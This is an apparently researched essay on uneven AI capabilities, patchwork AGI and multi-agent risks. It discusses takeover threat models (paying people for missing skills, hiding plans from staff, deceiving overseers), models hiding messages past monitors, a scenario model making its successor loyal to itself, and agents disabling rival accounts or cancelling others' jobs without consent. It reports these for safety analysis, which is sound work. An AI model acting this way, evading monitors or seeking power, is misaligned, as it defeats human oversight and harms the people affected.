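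The requirement that no member can do the task alone would exclude some networks that users would find completely general. A network could send every task on the list to an agent that can do it, without ever solving one that none of its members could do alone. This is close to what Drexler imagined. In practice, such a network could probably also combine its skills in longer projects, but monitors who counted only collaborations might be late to notice that it was general.

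Conversely, a network can pass that part of the test without any specialists. Anthropic's research team did so simply by searching more than a single agent could. A fair test would have to give the single agent the same tools and total budget.

Intelligence cores can be hard to identify from the traffic between agents, because heavy traffic might mean only that the agents are handling many simple payments. Agents can also be hard to count, because their owners can delete them, copy them or let them create sub-agents.

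### When people supply the missing skills

Some of a network's members could be people. The AI agents could hire a laboratory technician to handle test tubes, for example, or a lawyer to sign a document. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that this might make the idea trivial, because almost any network is general if people do whatever the AI can't. They therefore consider how much the people do and who is in charge. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and people do only narrow or physical tasks, the network still counts as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

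A company whose managers use AI for most of their work wouldn't pass this test, but a set of agents that ran the company and hired people for errands might. The test is in some tension with another part of the paper, which describes a mature economy of agents in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification". If people do the orchestration, they do much of the coordinating that the agents are supposed to do. An economy like that could be very capable without being a patchwork AGI, even in the weaker sense.

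### Networks as agents

A network with general capability isn't necessarily an agent. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish groups, such as a fully automated company, from markets, where prices coordinate many agents pursuing their own ends. Markets can solve problems that no trader understands, but a market probably doesn't have goals of its own. For companies, they draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group can have beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members.

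Voting shows how this can happen. Suppose three agents run a company that will launch a product only if demand is strong and costs are low.

| | Is demand strong? | Are costs low? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on the two questions and reasons from the results, it will launch the product, although two of its three agents think it shouldn't. This is a modest kind of group agency, but it shows that people can't always predict a group's decision from its members' beliefs without also knowing the group's procedure. It also matters for Ngo's worry about shareholder value, since services that aren't agents individually could form an agent together.

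*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a later stage, the possible move from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines AGI as roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. ASI would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. One of the paper's four pathways to ASI is through collectives of AGI agents. Such a collective could avoid some of the bureaucracy of human organisations, because an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee.

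The members of these collectives are already general, so the pathway concerns what many general agents could gain by working together. Genewein and colleagues suggest that specialisation could free up resources for more members and more specialised roles, just as Einstein could work on general relativity only because other people grew his food. But they don't know how large this effect will be for AI. They say that specialisation in today's collectives is often superficial and comes from giving a general model different prompts, so the gains often come from agents working in parallel.

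### An archipelago of experts

Even if a network of narrow agents could do everything people do, some researchers would deny that it was intelligent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that intelligence means doing "more with less" by applying a few compact ideas to many problems. The inverse square law, for instance, describes gravity, sound and electric force. They contrast intelligence of this kind with a vast assembly of calculators, each good at one thing.

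Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human expertise would fail this test. Neurologists diagnose heart cases poorly, and expert bridge players adapt to arbitrary rule changes less well than novices do. Kilov also describes a 1998 chess tournament in which Garry Kasparov and his opponents had computer assistance. Kasparov drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier, because the computers cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Kilov argues that if we call brittle, specialised human expertise intelligent, we should say the same of an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules.

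This argument is about what should count as general, and it doesn't show that anyone could build such a system or that it would work. It also addresses expertise more than breadth. A neurologist who misreads a heart scan can still drive home, argue with a builder and learn to use new software, and a network of specialists would need modules for all of those abilities.

One of Kilov's examples suggests that people often have the knowledge they need to solve a problem but don't recognise that it applies. In an experiment by Gick and Holyoak, people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The same approach works, because several weak rays can be aimed to meet at the tumour. In one version of the experiment, only 3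 of 15 people found this solution without a hint. In another, everyone found it when told to use the story. An archipelago would face the same difficulty. Current teams of models already do, and they did better when researchers told them which member was the expert.

### One general model, copied many times

An alternative to both forecasts is a network of copies of one general model. The copies might have different instructions and tools, but their skills would all come from the same training. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this, noting that copies might coordinate better and have fewer conflicting aims. But if each copy could do any of the work given the right tools and enough time, the model was already general, and the network only sped up the work.

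To help tell the two cases apart, testers could replace every specialist with a copy of the best general model, keep the tools and total budget the same, and measure how much worse the network performs. The limited evidence, from the small test of orchestrated teams by Kim and colleagues, favours copies. Replacing Stockfish or AlphaFold would hurt performance much more. The most likely network for now is therefore many copies of a few general models, which call on specialised programs for particular jobs. That is closer to Drexler's revised account than to a patchwork of agents that are all narrow.

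A patchwork AGI in the strict sense also requires a period when the network is general but no single member is. Progress in individual models could make that period short. Ethan Mollick already describes Claude Fable 5.2 as almost an AGI, at least for intellectual work on a computer.

The gaps that remain may also be the hardest for a network to fill, because its members can share a skill only if one of them has it. Agents A and B together, for example, can't do better than B's 50% in a single attempt at laboratory work. The leading models learn from similar text, so they probably share many weaknesses. If poor judgment is one of them, as METR's results suggest, adding more agents of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. Better judgment would then have to come from people or from a model trained in some other way.

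## The harm a system could do with a few strong skills

A gap in an agent's abilities makes the agent less useful to an employer and may also limit the harm it could do. Some disasters could happen only if a system did many different things well, but others would require just one strong skill.

### One skill or many

Agents A and B have the same average ability, but A's skills are much more uneven. Suppose someone used one of them for a harmful project that needed coding, web research, negotiation and laboratory work. Working alone, A would succeed 1.4% of the time and B 6.25%. If the project needed only coding, A would succeed 95% of the time and B 50%. The uneven agent is therefore less dangerous when a harmful project needs every skill, and much more dangerous when it needs only the agent's best one.

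When a project requires every skill, a system's chance of finishing it can't exceed its success rate at its weakest skill. Because A succeeds at only 10% of laboratory work, its chance can't exceed 10%, however good it becomes at everything else. Making A perfect at coding would raise its chance from 1.4% to 1.5%, while raising its laboratory success rate to 50% would raise it to 7.1%.

An unreliable agent is also more of a threat where attempts take few resources and one failure doesn't spoil the next attempt. A way of breaking into computers that fails 99 times in 100 will still succeed about ten times against 1,000 targets. But a system that tried to seize control of a government would probably get few second chances, because people who noticed a failure would try to stop it.

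Many harms fit neither structure exactly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against any general formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors, because a zero for any one of them would make the total risk zero. A system with no tools can still contribute to harm if a person acts on its output. A single action can have lasting effects even if the system then stops, and in a fragile network one failure might set off others with no further involvement from AI.

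Permanent harm is harder to produce. People live in many places and circumstances, and they can adapt and rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore hold that an argument that humanity would go extinct must explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. An agent with one strong skill might start a disaster, but it is much less clear that the agent could sustain it while people tried to stop it.

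### What a takeover would require

Researchers discuss takeover more than any other harm that would require many skills. In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting power over people against their wishes. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) bases its argument on systems that meet three conditions.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people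 from switching it off, and it would use the answers in its plans.

AlphaGo meets only one of these conditions. It plans, but it models only the Go board, and nobody gains much power by playing Go well. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request may have a lot of information about power, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as an agentic planner unless it chooses its output to promote objectives of its own.

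A system can meet the condition of advanced capability and still have many weaknesses, because the condition covers only "some set" of tasks. Carlsmith says explicitly that his argument doesn't require AGI or superintelligence. But he deliberately set the threshold low, so it includes systems that wouldn't be very threatening even in large numbers. He also doubts that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. Meeting the three conditions is only the first of six steps in his argument, from which he estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. He later raised that estimate to more than 10%.

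The argument requires both agentic planning and strategic awareness, because together they explain why a system would seek power at all. These abilities require some breadth, since a system can't foresee the results of gaining power unless its model of the world covers people, money, computers and institutions. A Go program or a protein predictor is too narrow for this, but a language model that has learned from much of what people have written could be broad enough, even if its abilities are uneven. The argument therefore requires a system to have a broad understanding of the world and to excel in a few areas.

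Dung, whose account of agency has five dimensions, takes a similar view of what makes power-seeking possible. Some goal-directedness is necessary, since a system without goals won't systematically gather power. Planning matters because disempowering humanity would probably take many careful steps. Low autonomy and low efficacy give some protection, because a system that waits for prompts or acts only through people can't work against those people for long once they notice. Dung leaves the effect of intentionality open. A system that can revise its own goals may be harder to predict, but some philosophers think it would be less prone to dangerous power-seeking.

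The protection that low autonomy and efficacy provide depends on people noticing and objecting. Dung points out that a system could deceive the people it relies on, or find ways to become more autonomous. Some people might also deliberately use a system to hurt others. None of the five dimensions is a skill in a particular domain, so Dung's account doesn't settle how many such skills a dangerous system would need.

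### Replacing a missing skill

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave an influential list of six relevant skills, which he called "superpowers". He thought a system that far exceeded people at these skills could use them to gain control. Carlsmith's discussion of how a system might gain power suggests substitutes for most of them.

| Bostrom's superpower | What it could provide | What might replace it |
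|---|---|---|
| Improving AI systems | Gains in every other skill | Developers who keep upgrading the system |
| Strategy | Plans that survive opposition | Very little, unless a person shares the aim |
| Social manipulation | Human help | Money |
| Hacking | Computing power, money, control of machines | Rented computers, paid hackers |
| Technology research | New equipment and weapons | Existing technology |
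| Economic productivity | Money | Theft, or a rich backer |

Money is the most versatile substitute for missing skills because it buys labour, software and computing time. A system that can't do lab work can pay someone to do it. It might be able to earn the money legally: Carlsmith thinks selling useful goods and services could be a system's main route to power.

Suppose agent A hires people for the negotiation and the laboratory work in the four-skill project, and each of them succeeds 90% of the time. Its chance of finishing rises from 1.4% to 57.7%. If each helper also has an independent 30% chance of reporting the project in time to stop it, the figure falls to 28.3%. That is still far higher than A's chance alone, but A now has to hide what it is doing from its own staff. Carlsmith notes that factories and laboratories are also hard to hide. Human staff will offer less protection as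 more of the world's factories and vehicles run without people.

Strategy is the hardest skill to replace. A technician can do one task without knowing what it is for, but someone who plans a whole campaign has to know its purpose. A person who shared that purpose could supply the strategy, but the danger would then be a human with a powerful tool rather than a system that seeks power for itself. At present, judgment seems to be a weak point of the leading models. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful. This weakness makes takeover somewhat less worrying for now, but it doesn't protect against misuse by a person with good judgment and bad intentions.

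An uneven system might also get caught early. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave more often in situations where people can correct them, which would give the world "warning shots". An agent that was excellent at hacking but poor at predicting people might provide several of these. But he suspects that the ability to see the benefits of power is closely related to the ability to see the risk of getting caught. If so, the period of clumsy attempts could be short or might never happen.

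### AI research as a route to other skills

Skill at AI research is a special case, because a system that had it could help to build the skills it lacked. In 2014, Bostrom thought that a system with the superpower of improving AI systems could develop all the other superpowers. He added that a system brilliant at strategy might also develop them, for example by arranging for human researchers to work on improving it.

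*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, relies heavily on this step. In the scenario, a fictional company is running 200,000 copies of a model that writes code better than any person in March 2027. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times normal speed. By September the company has a model that is better than any human at all of AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The September model also tries to make its successor loyal to itself. In this way, a system strong only at AI research could influence the goals of broader systems as well as their skills.

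Even in the scenario, the coders of March 2027 do as much work as 1.5 million people at normal speed but make algorithms improve only about four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns. The gain would also be fourfold if three quarters of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before.

Carlsmith gives reasons to expect such delays, as do Sienicki and Sienicki. Gaining a new ability can take computing power, trial and error, and data from the real world. If training the original system was very expensive, training a better one may cost even more. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three claims that people often treat as one: that AI can assist AI research, that better AI then assists it more, and that the process could continue with little human direction. There is good evidence for the first claim. AlphaEvolve, a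 Google DeepMind system, combined a language model's proposals with automatic tests and improved some of the infrastructure used to train AI, though people supplied the objectives and the tests.

AlphaEvolve depends on automatic tests, which suggests that automated research would first close gaps in fields that have such tests, such as mathematics and programming. Sales and legal strategy mostly don't have them. Sixty rounds of training on real sales, at three months each, would take 15 years. A better learning method that needed only six rounds would cut this to 18 months, but faster chips alone wouldn't help, because most of the time is spent waiting for customers. Automated AI research might therefore make systems more uneven for a while before it made them broader.

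Research agents also have gaps in their abilities. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for two AI research projects, but reviewers rejected the papers they produced. This fits the early stage of *AI 2027*, in which agents are better at coding than at research judgment. The scenario's path to broad ability depends on their judgment improving within months of their coding, which is the step with the least evidence.

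A system might not need to close all the gaps in its abilities to take over. If it improved enough at strategy and persuasion, it could pay people to do the laboratory work, so its slow progress in laboratory skills would delay a takeover less than the training times suggest.

### Cyber attacks in 2026

Cyber attacks are the clearest current example of harm from one strong skill. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents. The attackers used scaffolds that security experts had built to test defences, and ran them on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers. One such scaffold was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has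 warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The methods and weaknesses were familiar to the NCSC, and the tools gave typical attackers no new abilities. But the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned from their failures immediately, and cost little to run at scale. They could find a forgotten access key within minutes, where it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

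An AI system can therefore increase harm without outperforming the best humans at anything, which is a much lower threshold than Carlsmith's. It can do this by making attempts cheaper. Suppose each successful break-in is worth $10,000 to a criminal. If a human attempt costs $500 and works 2% of the time, each success costs $25,000 and the criminal loses money. If an agent's attempt costs $5 and works 0.5% of the time, each success costs $1,000. The agent makes the crime profitable even though each attempt is only a quarter as likely to succeed.

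The agents' activity was noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. The agency also says that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

People supplied most of what the agents lacked, including the motive. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change what attackers want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The NCSC had earlier forecast, correctly, that most groups would repurpose available models instead of building their own. The underlying models are therefore general, and the agents are narrow only in the role that attackers give them. These attacks show how one strong skill can help a person with bad intentions, but they are weaker evidence about systems built for a single purpose.

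The skill is also improving. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models prompted this by solving the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The institute hadn't planted a flaw for them to find. Solving a test is easier than defeating a real organisation whose staff are defending it, but the result makes it less safe to assume that agents will find only old mistakes. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* had already warned in November of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

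The harm a better attacker can do also depends on the defence. Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", which exceed what people can do today, from "superpowers", which would give a system a decisive advantage over everyone else. If defenders have equally good AI, superhuman hacking might not be a superpower. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) gives some evidence that defenders are benefiting. Major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Even so, David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on automated defences.

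### How far a specialist's effects can spread

A skilled system can do harm only if it has some way to affect the world. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that intelligence alone is not enough to make a system dangerous, and that a high benchmark score by itself is little evidence of danger. A system's effective power also depends on how far it can act without approval, what money and tools it can use, which decisions people have delegated to it, and how it is connected to other systems and institutions. Even a system of modest ability can have large effects if many organisations use it or if it has a critical job. They add that this doesn't show that today's systems could cause an existential catastrophe, a claim that would need a much longer argument.

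Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give more weight to breadth. They think highly specialised agents may cause serious problems within their domains but are unlikely to have effects across several sectors. General-purpose agents could carry risks from one sector to another, or behave unexpectedly when people use them in ways nobody planned for. They therefore treat generality as one factor in deciding whether the rules for an agent should cover one domain or many.

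Their view fits many specialists. AlphaGo could lose every match without affecting anyone outside Go, and the harm from a system that misreads X-rays stays within medicine. It fits less well when other sectors depend on the specialist's domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves give controllers of critical infrastructure their top grade for efficacy. An agent that ran a national electricity grid might have low generality because it could do nothing else, but a serious mistake could still stop trains, close shops and leave hospitals on emergency power.

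Ordinary software has already caused failures of this kind. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. The product had essentially one job, protecting computers from attack. Its failure affected many sectors because companies in all of them had installed it. The cyber attacks of 2026 similarly reached several sectors because nearly every organisation runs software with weaknesses.

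Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are probably right that a specialist is less likely than a general agent to turn up somewhere unexpected. But the number of sectors a specialist can affect depends more on who relies on it than on how many things it can do. How many organisations use the same system also matters. If 1,000 organisations each ran a different system, and each system failed independently on one day in 100, about ten would fail on a typical day and the other organisations could help. If they all ran the same system and every copy failed at once, all 1,000 organisations would be hit on one day in 100, with no failures on the other days.

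## Risks that arise when complementary systems interact

In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook up to about $24 million by repeatedly adjusting to each other's prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) cites the case. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival, and the other always charges 27% more because its seller has better reviews. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.27 ≈ 1.26 in every round, so a $100 book passes $24 million in 55 rounds. Testing either program against a fixed price would not reveal the problem.

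Agents based on language models can affect one another in many more ways than this, and they will have more opportunities to do so. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says it is plausible that interactions between agents will eventually outnumber those that involve people.

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of such groups by what the agents are trying to achieve.

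| Failure | The agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Their actions don't fit together |
| Conflict | Different, but partly compatible | They miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none |
| Collusion | Meant to compete | They cooperate at someone else's expense |

They also list seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics (such as the textbook's price spiral), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weak security.

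### What tests of single agents miss

Agents A and B together would finish the four-skill project 17.8% of the time if handovers were perfect, though neither would exceed 6.25% alone. Suppose the project is harmful, and a safety rule blocks any agent with more than a 10% chance of completing it. Both agents would pass, but the pair would be well over the limit. The patchwork AGI hypothesis applies the same reasoning to general capability, but a dangerous combination might need only two members. Testing every combination is impractical, because 20 agents can form 190 pairs and more than a million larger groups.

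A partner can help a system plan, as well as supply skill in a particular domain. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a component that picks actions without looking ahead learns to plan once a second component estimates how promising each situation is. Hammond and colleagues conclude that a safety limit on one agent, such as a short memory, may not constrain a group. In early 2025 they called this part of their argument speculative, and they had no example of dangerous group abilities in advanced agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* now describes a case in which agents gained abilities from one another, and finds no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the group. People who misuse AI can also use several systems, so testing each one separately may understate the risk.

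### Specialists with incompatible habits

Hammond and colleagues used two copies of GPT-3.5 to demonstrate miscoordination. They trained one on American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance pass, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. When the two specialists shared a simulated road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 trials. Copies without this training blocked it in 2 of 40.

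These models were weak by current standards, and they had to act without first agreeing on a rule. A single message might have solved the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating, except when they have no time to do so. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which come from agents' incentives and could get worse as agents become more capable.

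### One agent for each person

Conflict can arise even when everyone's request is reasonable. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied people who share a limited resource and each have their own agent. It compared these separate agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. The 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue of software changes before a release, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings. Some results for Claude Opus 5 follow, as a share of the best possible outcome.

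| Shared resource | Coordinator | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the group orders, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The reasons varied. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four members to sixteen. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a measure of total output would have favoured behaviour most users would resent.

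In the group orders, the problem was often timing. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't received it when it paid. More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when the agents relied on shared notes and the calendar (81.0%) than when they could message one another (69.5%).

Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting, but none that worked in all of them. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 orders, compared with 46% when they reran the same orders unchanged. Restricting payment to a team leader barely helped. With the computing budget, however, a leader told to rank jobs by value lifted teams of four and eight above the coordinator. Firmer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95%, also above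 the coordinator, although the coordinator did not get those instructions. Separate agents can therefore work well, but someone first has to find out what goes wrong in each setting.

Agents with directly opposed instructions can sabotage one another as well as waste a budget. Anthropic gave three Claude agents incompatible tasks in one software project without telling them about each other. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, the agents treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction and escalated, for example by disabling rival accounts.

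### Collusion

Many German petrol stations began to use adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Each algorithm could learn from experience that undercutting a rival starts a price war, without being programmed to collude. These systems were simple, so collusion doesn't require general intelligence or even language.

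*Institutional AI* (2026) discusses remedies borrowed from company regulation, including penalties, audits, and leniency for cartel members who report the cartel. Some are hard to apply to agents. An owner can delete an agent and start another under a new name, and investigators may struggle to tell harmful collusion from the cooperation that makes a team useful.

### Errors passed along a chain

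An error rate that is acceptable in one agent can cause serious problems when agents work in a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked after each step whether the text still supported correct answers to ten factual questions. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which an editor who saw a single rewrite could easily miss.

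Instructions can drift in the same way. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) points out that when one agent sets a goal for a second, which sets a goal for a third, the person's original request constrains each new goal less. It also warns that many low-risk decisions can add up to a large risk. If each automatic decision had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one such harm in 1,000 decisions would be 63%.

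### Responsibility that no agent holds

Dividing a task can also leave nobody in charge of the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. Every member of a team ran the same Claude model, so the coders were specialists only by role.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

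Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did, because their programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A second task, recommending news articles, involved a trade-off between page views and avoiding misinformation. On that task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who measured the gap on one task would have learned little about the gap on the other.

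Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged over all five models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so they account for 84% of it. The explanation worked less well on the news task, where the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

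The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The tests of the remedies provide stronger evidence, because the researchers changed one thing at a time.

| Change to the sepsis team | Extra cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 |
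| One coder in charge of safety | 26.4 |
| Specification and safety lead together | 31.8 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The safety lead could change any file, whoever had written it. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The combined remedy was also the most reliable on the news task, though it left Opus 4.6 teams 8 points behind. In a third experiment, on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1 teams' scores above the single agent's.

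The coders' behaviour was defensible. Developers train agents to stay within their instructions, and a coder that rewrote other agents' files whenever it disagreed would cause other problems. An organisation can appoint a safety lead only if it controls the whole team. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, devotes a separate chapter to agents under "singular governance". When agents belong to different people, as in the experiments on shared resources, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a lead.

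### Different systems as checks on one another

Groups can also be safer than single agents, because one member can catch another's mistakes. This helps less when the members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents check a piece of work, and each misses 10% of serious errors. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss a given error only 0.1% of the time, but if they are copies with identical blind spots, all three will miss it 10% of the time, and the second and third checks will catch nothing new.

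Partial overlap is nearly as bad. If each of the three agents misses 10% of errors, half of them errors that none of the three can detect and the other half missed independently, then 5.01% of errors get past all three. Adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot couldn't bring that below 5%.

This is a reason to prefer a mixture of systems. In the sepsis experiment, every reviewer ran the same model as the coder it reviewed, so the failed reviews aren't evidence against mixing systems. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of base models to power many agents, which would make shared failures more likely. They suggest diversifying the underlying models as one response.

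Copies can also fail together by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), a group of nine agents could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six chose resource A and at least two chose B. When the agents in each group received different random numbers, the overall share of requests for A hardly changed. But the choices within each group became more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job.

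Differences between models can also cause failures. The two driving models blocked the ambulance because they differed, and two copies of either one would have moved to the same side. A group of models therefore needs common rules for acting together and different ways of finding errors, and it may be hard to get both from the same set of models.

Specialists also leave records when they pass work to one another. An overseer can read a message between two agents more easily than the internal calculations of one large model. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI. But agents may hide information in their messages. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers asked models to hide messages in ordinary text, and GPT-4 got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

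### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should trade services within a controlled market, protected by four layers of safeguards.

| Layer | Examples | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Automatic halts, verified owners, limited permissions | Price spirals, agents that exceed their role |
| Safety of each agent | Tests of robustness, a reliable way to stop the agent | Faulty or easily manipulated agents |
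| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking, independent human overseers, simulated attacks | Collusion, unexpected group abilities |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, international standards | Careless owners, excessive concentration of power |

Market design does the most to prevent bad interactions. An automatic halt, like those on stock exchanges, would have stopped the textbook's price long before it reached $24 million. A market could also require agents to deposit money before taking on a high-stakes task, which they would lose if an independent AI judge found them negligent. Fees could discourage agents from filling a shared database with duplicates that slow everyone else down. But safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more.

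The second layer sets minimum standards for entering the market. These would exclude an agent that obeys malicious text on a web page but admit both driving models, since each follows its own country's rules. The standards must also cover delegated work, because stopping one agent achieves little if other agents continue the tasks it gave them.

Monitoring is meant to catch what those tests miss. Agents might learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues want some thresholds kept secret and changed over time. Investigators would also need tools to trace a harmful result back through a long series of messages.

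Regulation mostly works after the fact, but the prospect of paying for harm gives owners a reason to prevent it. Courts may struggle to determine which of many agents caused a loss. Company law offers a precedent, since it can hold a firm liable without establishing which employee was at fault. Insurers could add pressure by charging more for risky agents or refusing to cover them.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the layers provide strong protection only if they tend to fail in different circumstances. If the trading agents, the AI judges and the monitoring system all ran on one base model, a single blind spot could defeat several layers at once. The market's central registry would be another shared weakness, since anyone who captured it could switch off the safeguards or turn them against others. Many of the proposed measures still need to be developed.

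### The cost of isolation

The market is meant to be insulated from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, but agents are useful largely because they affect those things. An agent that can't place an order or change a live database can only advise. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "leakage problem". Every channel that lets useful work out could also let harm out, so they favour a partly open market in which monitors watch each channel and people approve important actions.

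Human approval may not keep up with the number of actions agents take. If agents took a million actions a day and each check lasted five minutes, checking them all would take about 10,400 people working eight-hour days. Checking only the riskiest 1% would take about 104 people, but those actions would first have to be identified, and the harm may come from a series of steps that each look trivial. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable group of agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its work.

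They suggest running several trial markets, beginning with narrow uses that are easy to control. The trials would provide evidence about how much is lost by insulating a market, but they would do little about the agents that already edit shared code and update customer records outside any such market.

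## Keeping systems narrow as a safety measure

Besides restricting how an agent can affect the world, a developer can try to build one that lacks the skills to do much harm. Carlsmith discusses this as a way to control a system's capabilities when nobody is sure how to control its objectives. An AI that excelled at one kind of scientific research but couldn't hack computers, persuade people or plan a war would be much less dangerous than one that could do all of these, and it might be just as useful for curing cancer. A less capable system is also easier to predict and correct, and it has more reason to cooperate with people because it would probably fail if it tried to overpower them.

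Carlsmith also lists drawbacks of keeping systems narrow. A specialised factory robot may be useless once the factory changes its product. Several specialists can take more resources to build and store than one generalist. They are also harder to coordinate, which is why people would rather have one personal assistant than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. For some jobs, such as designing a railway system or running a company, there may be too little data to train a specialist directly, so developers would have to start with a system that had learned broadly.

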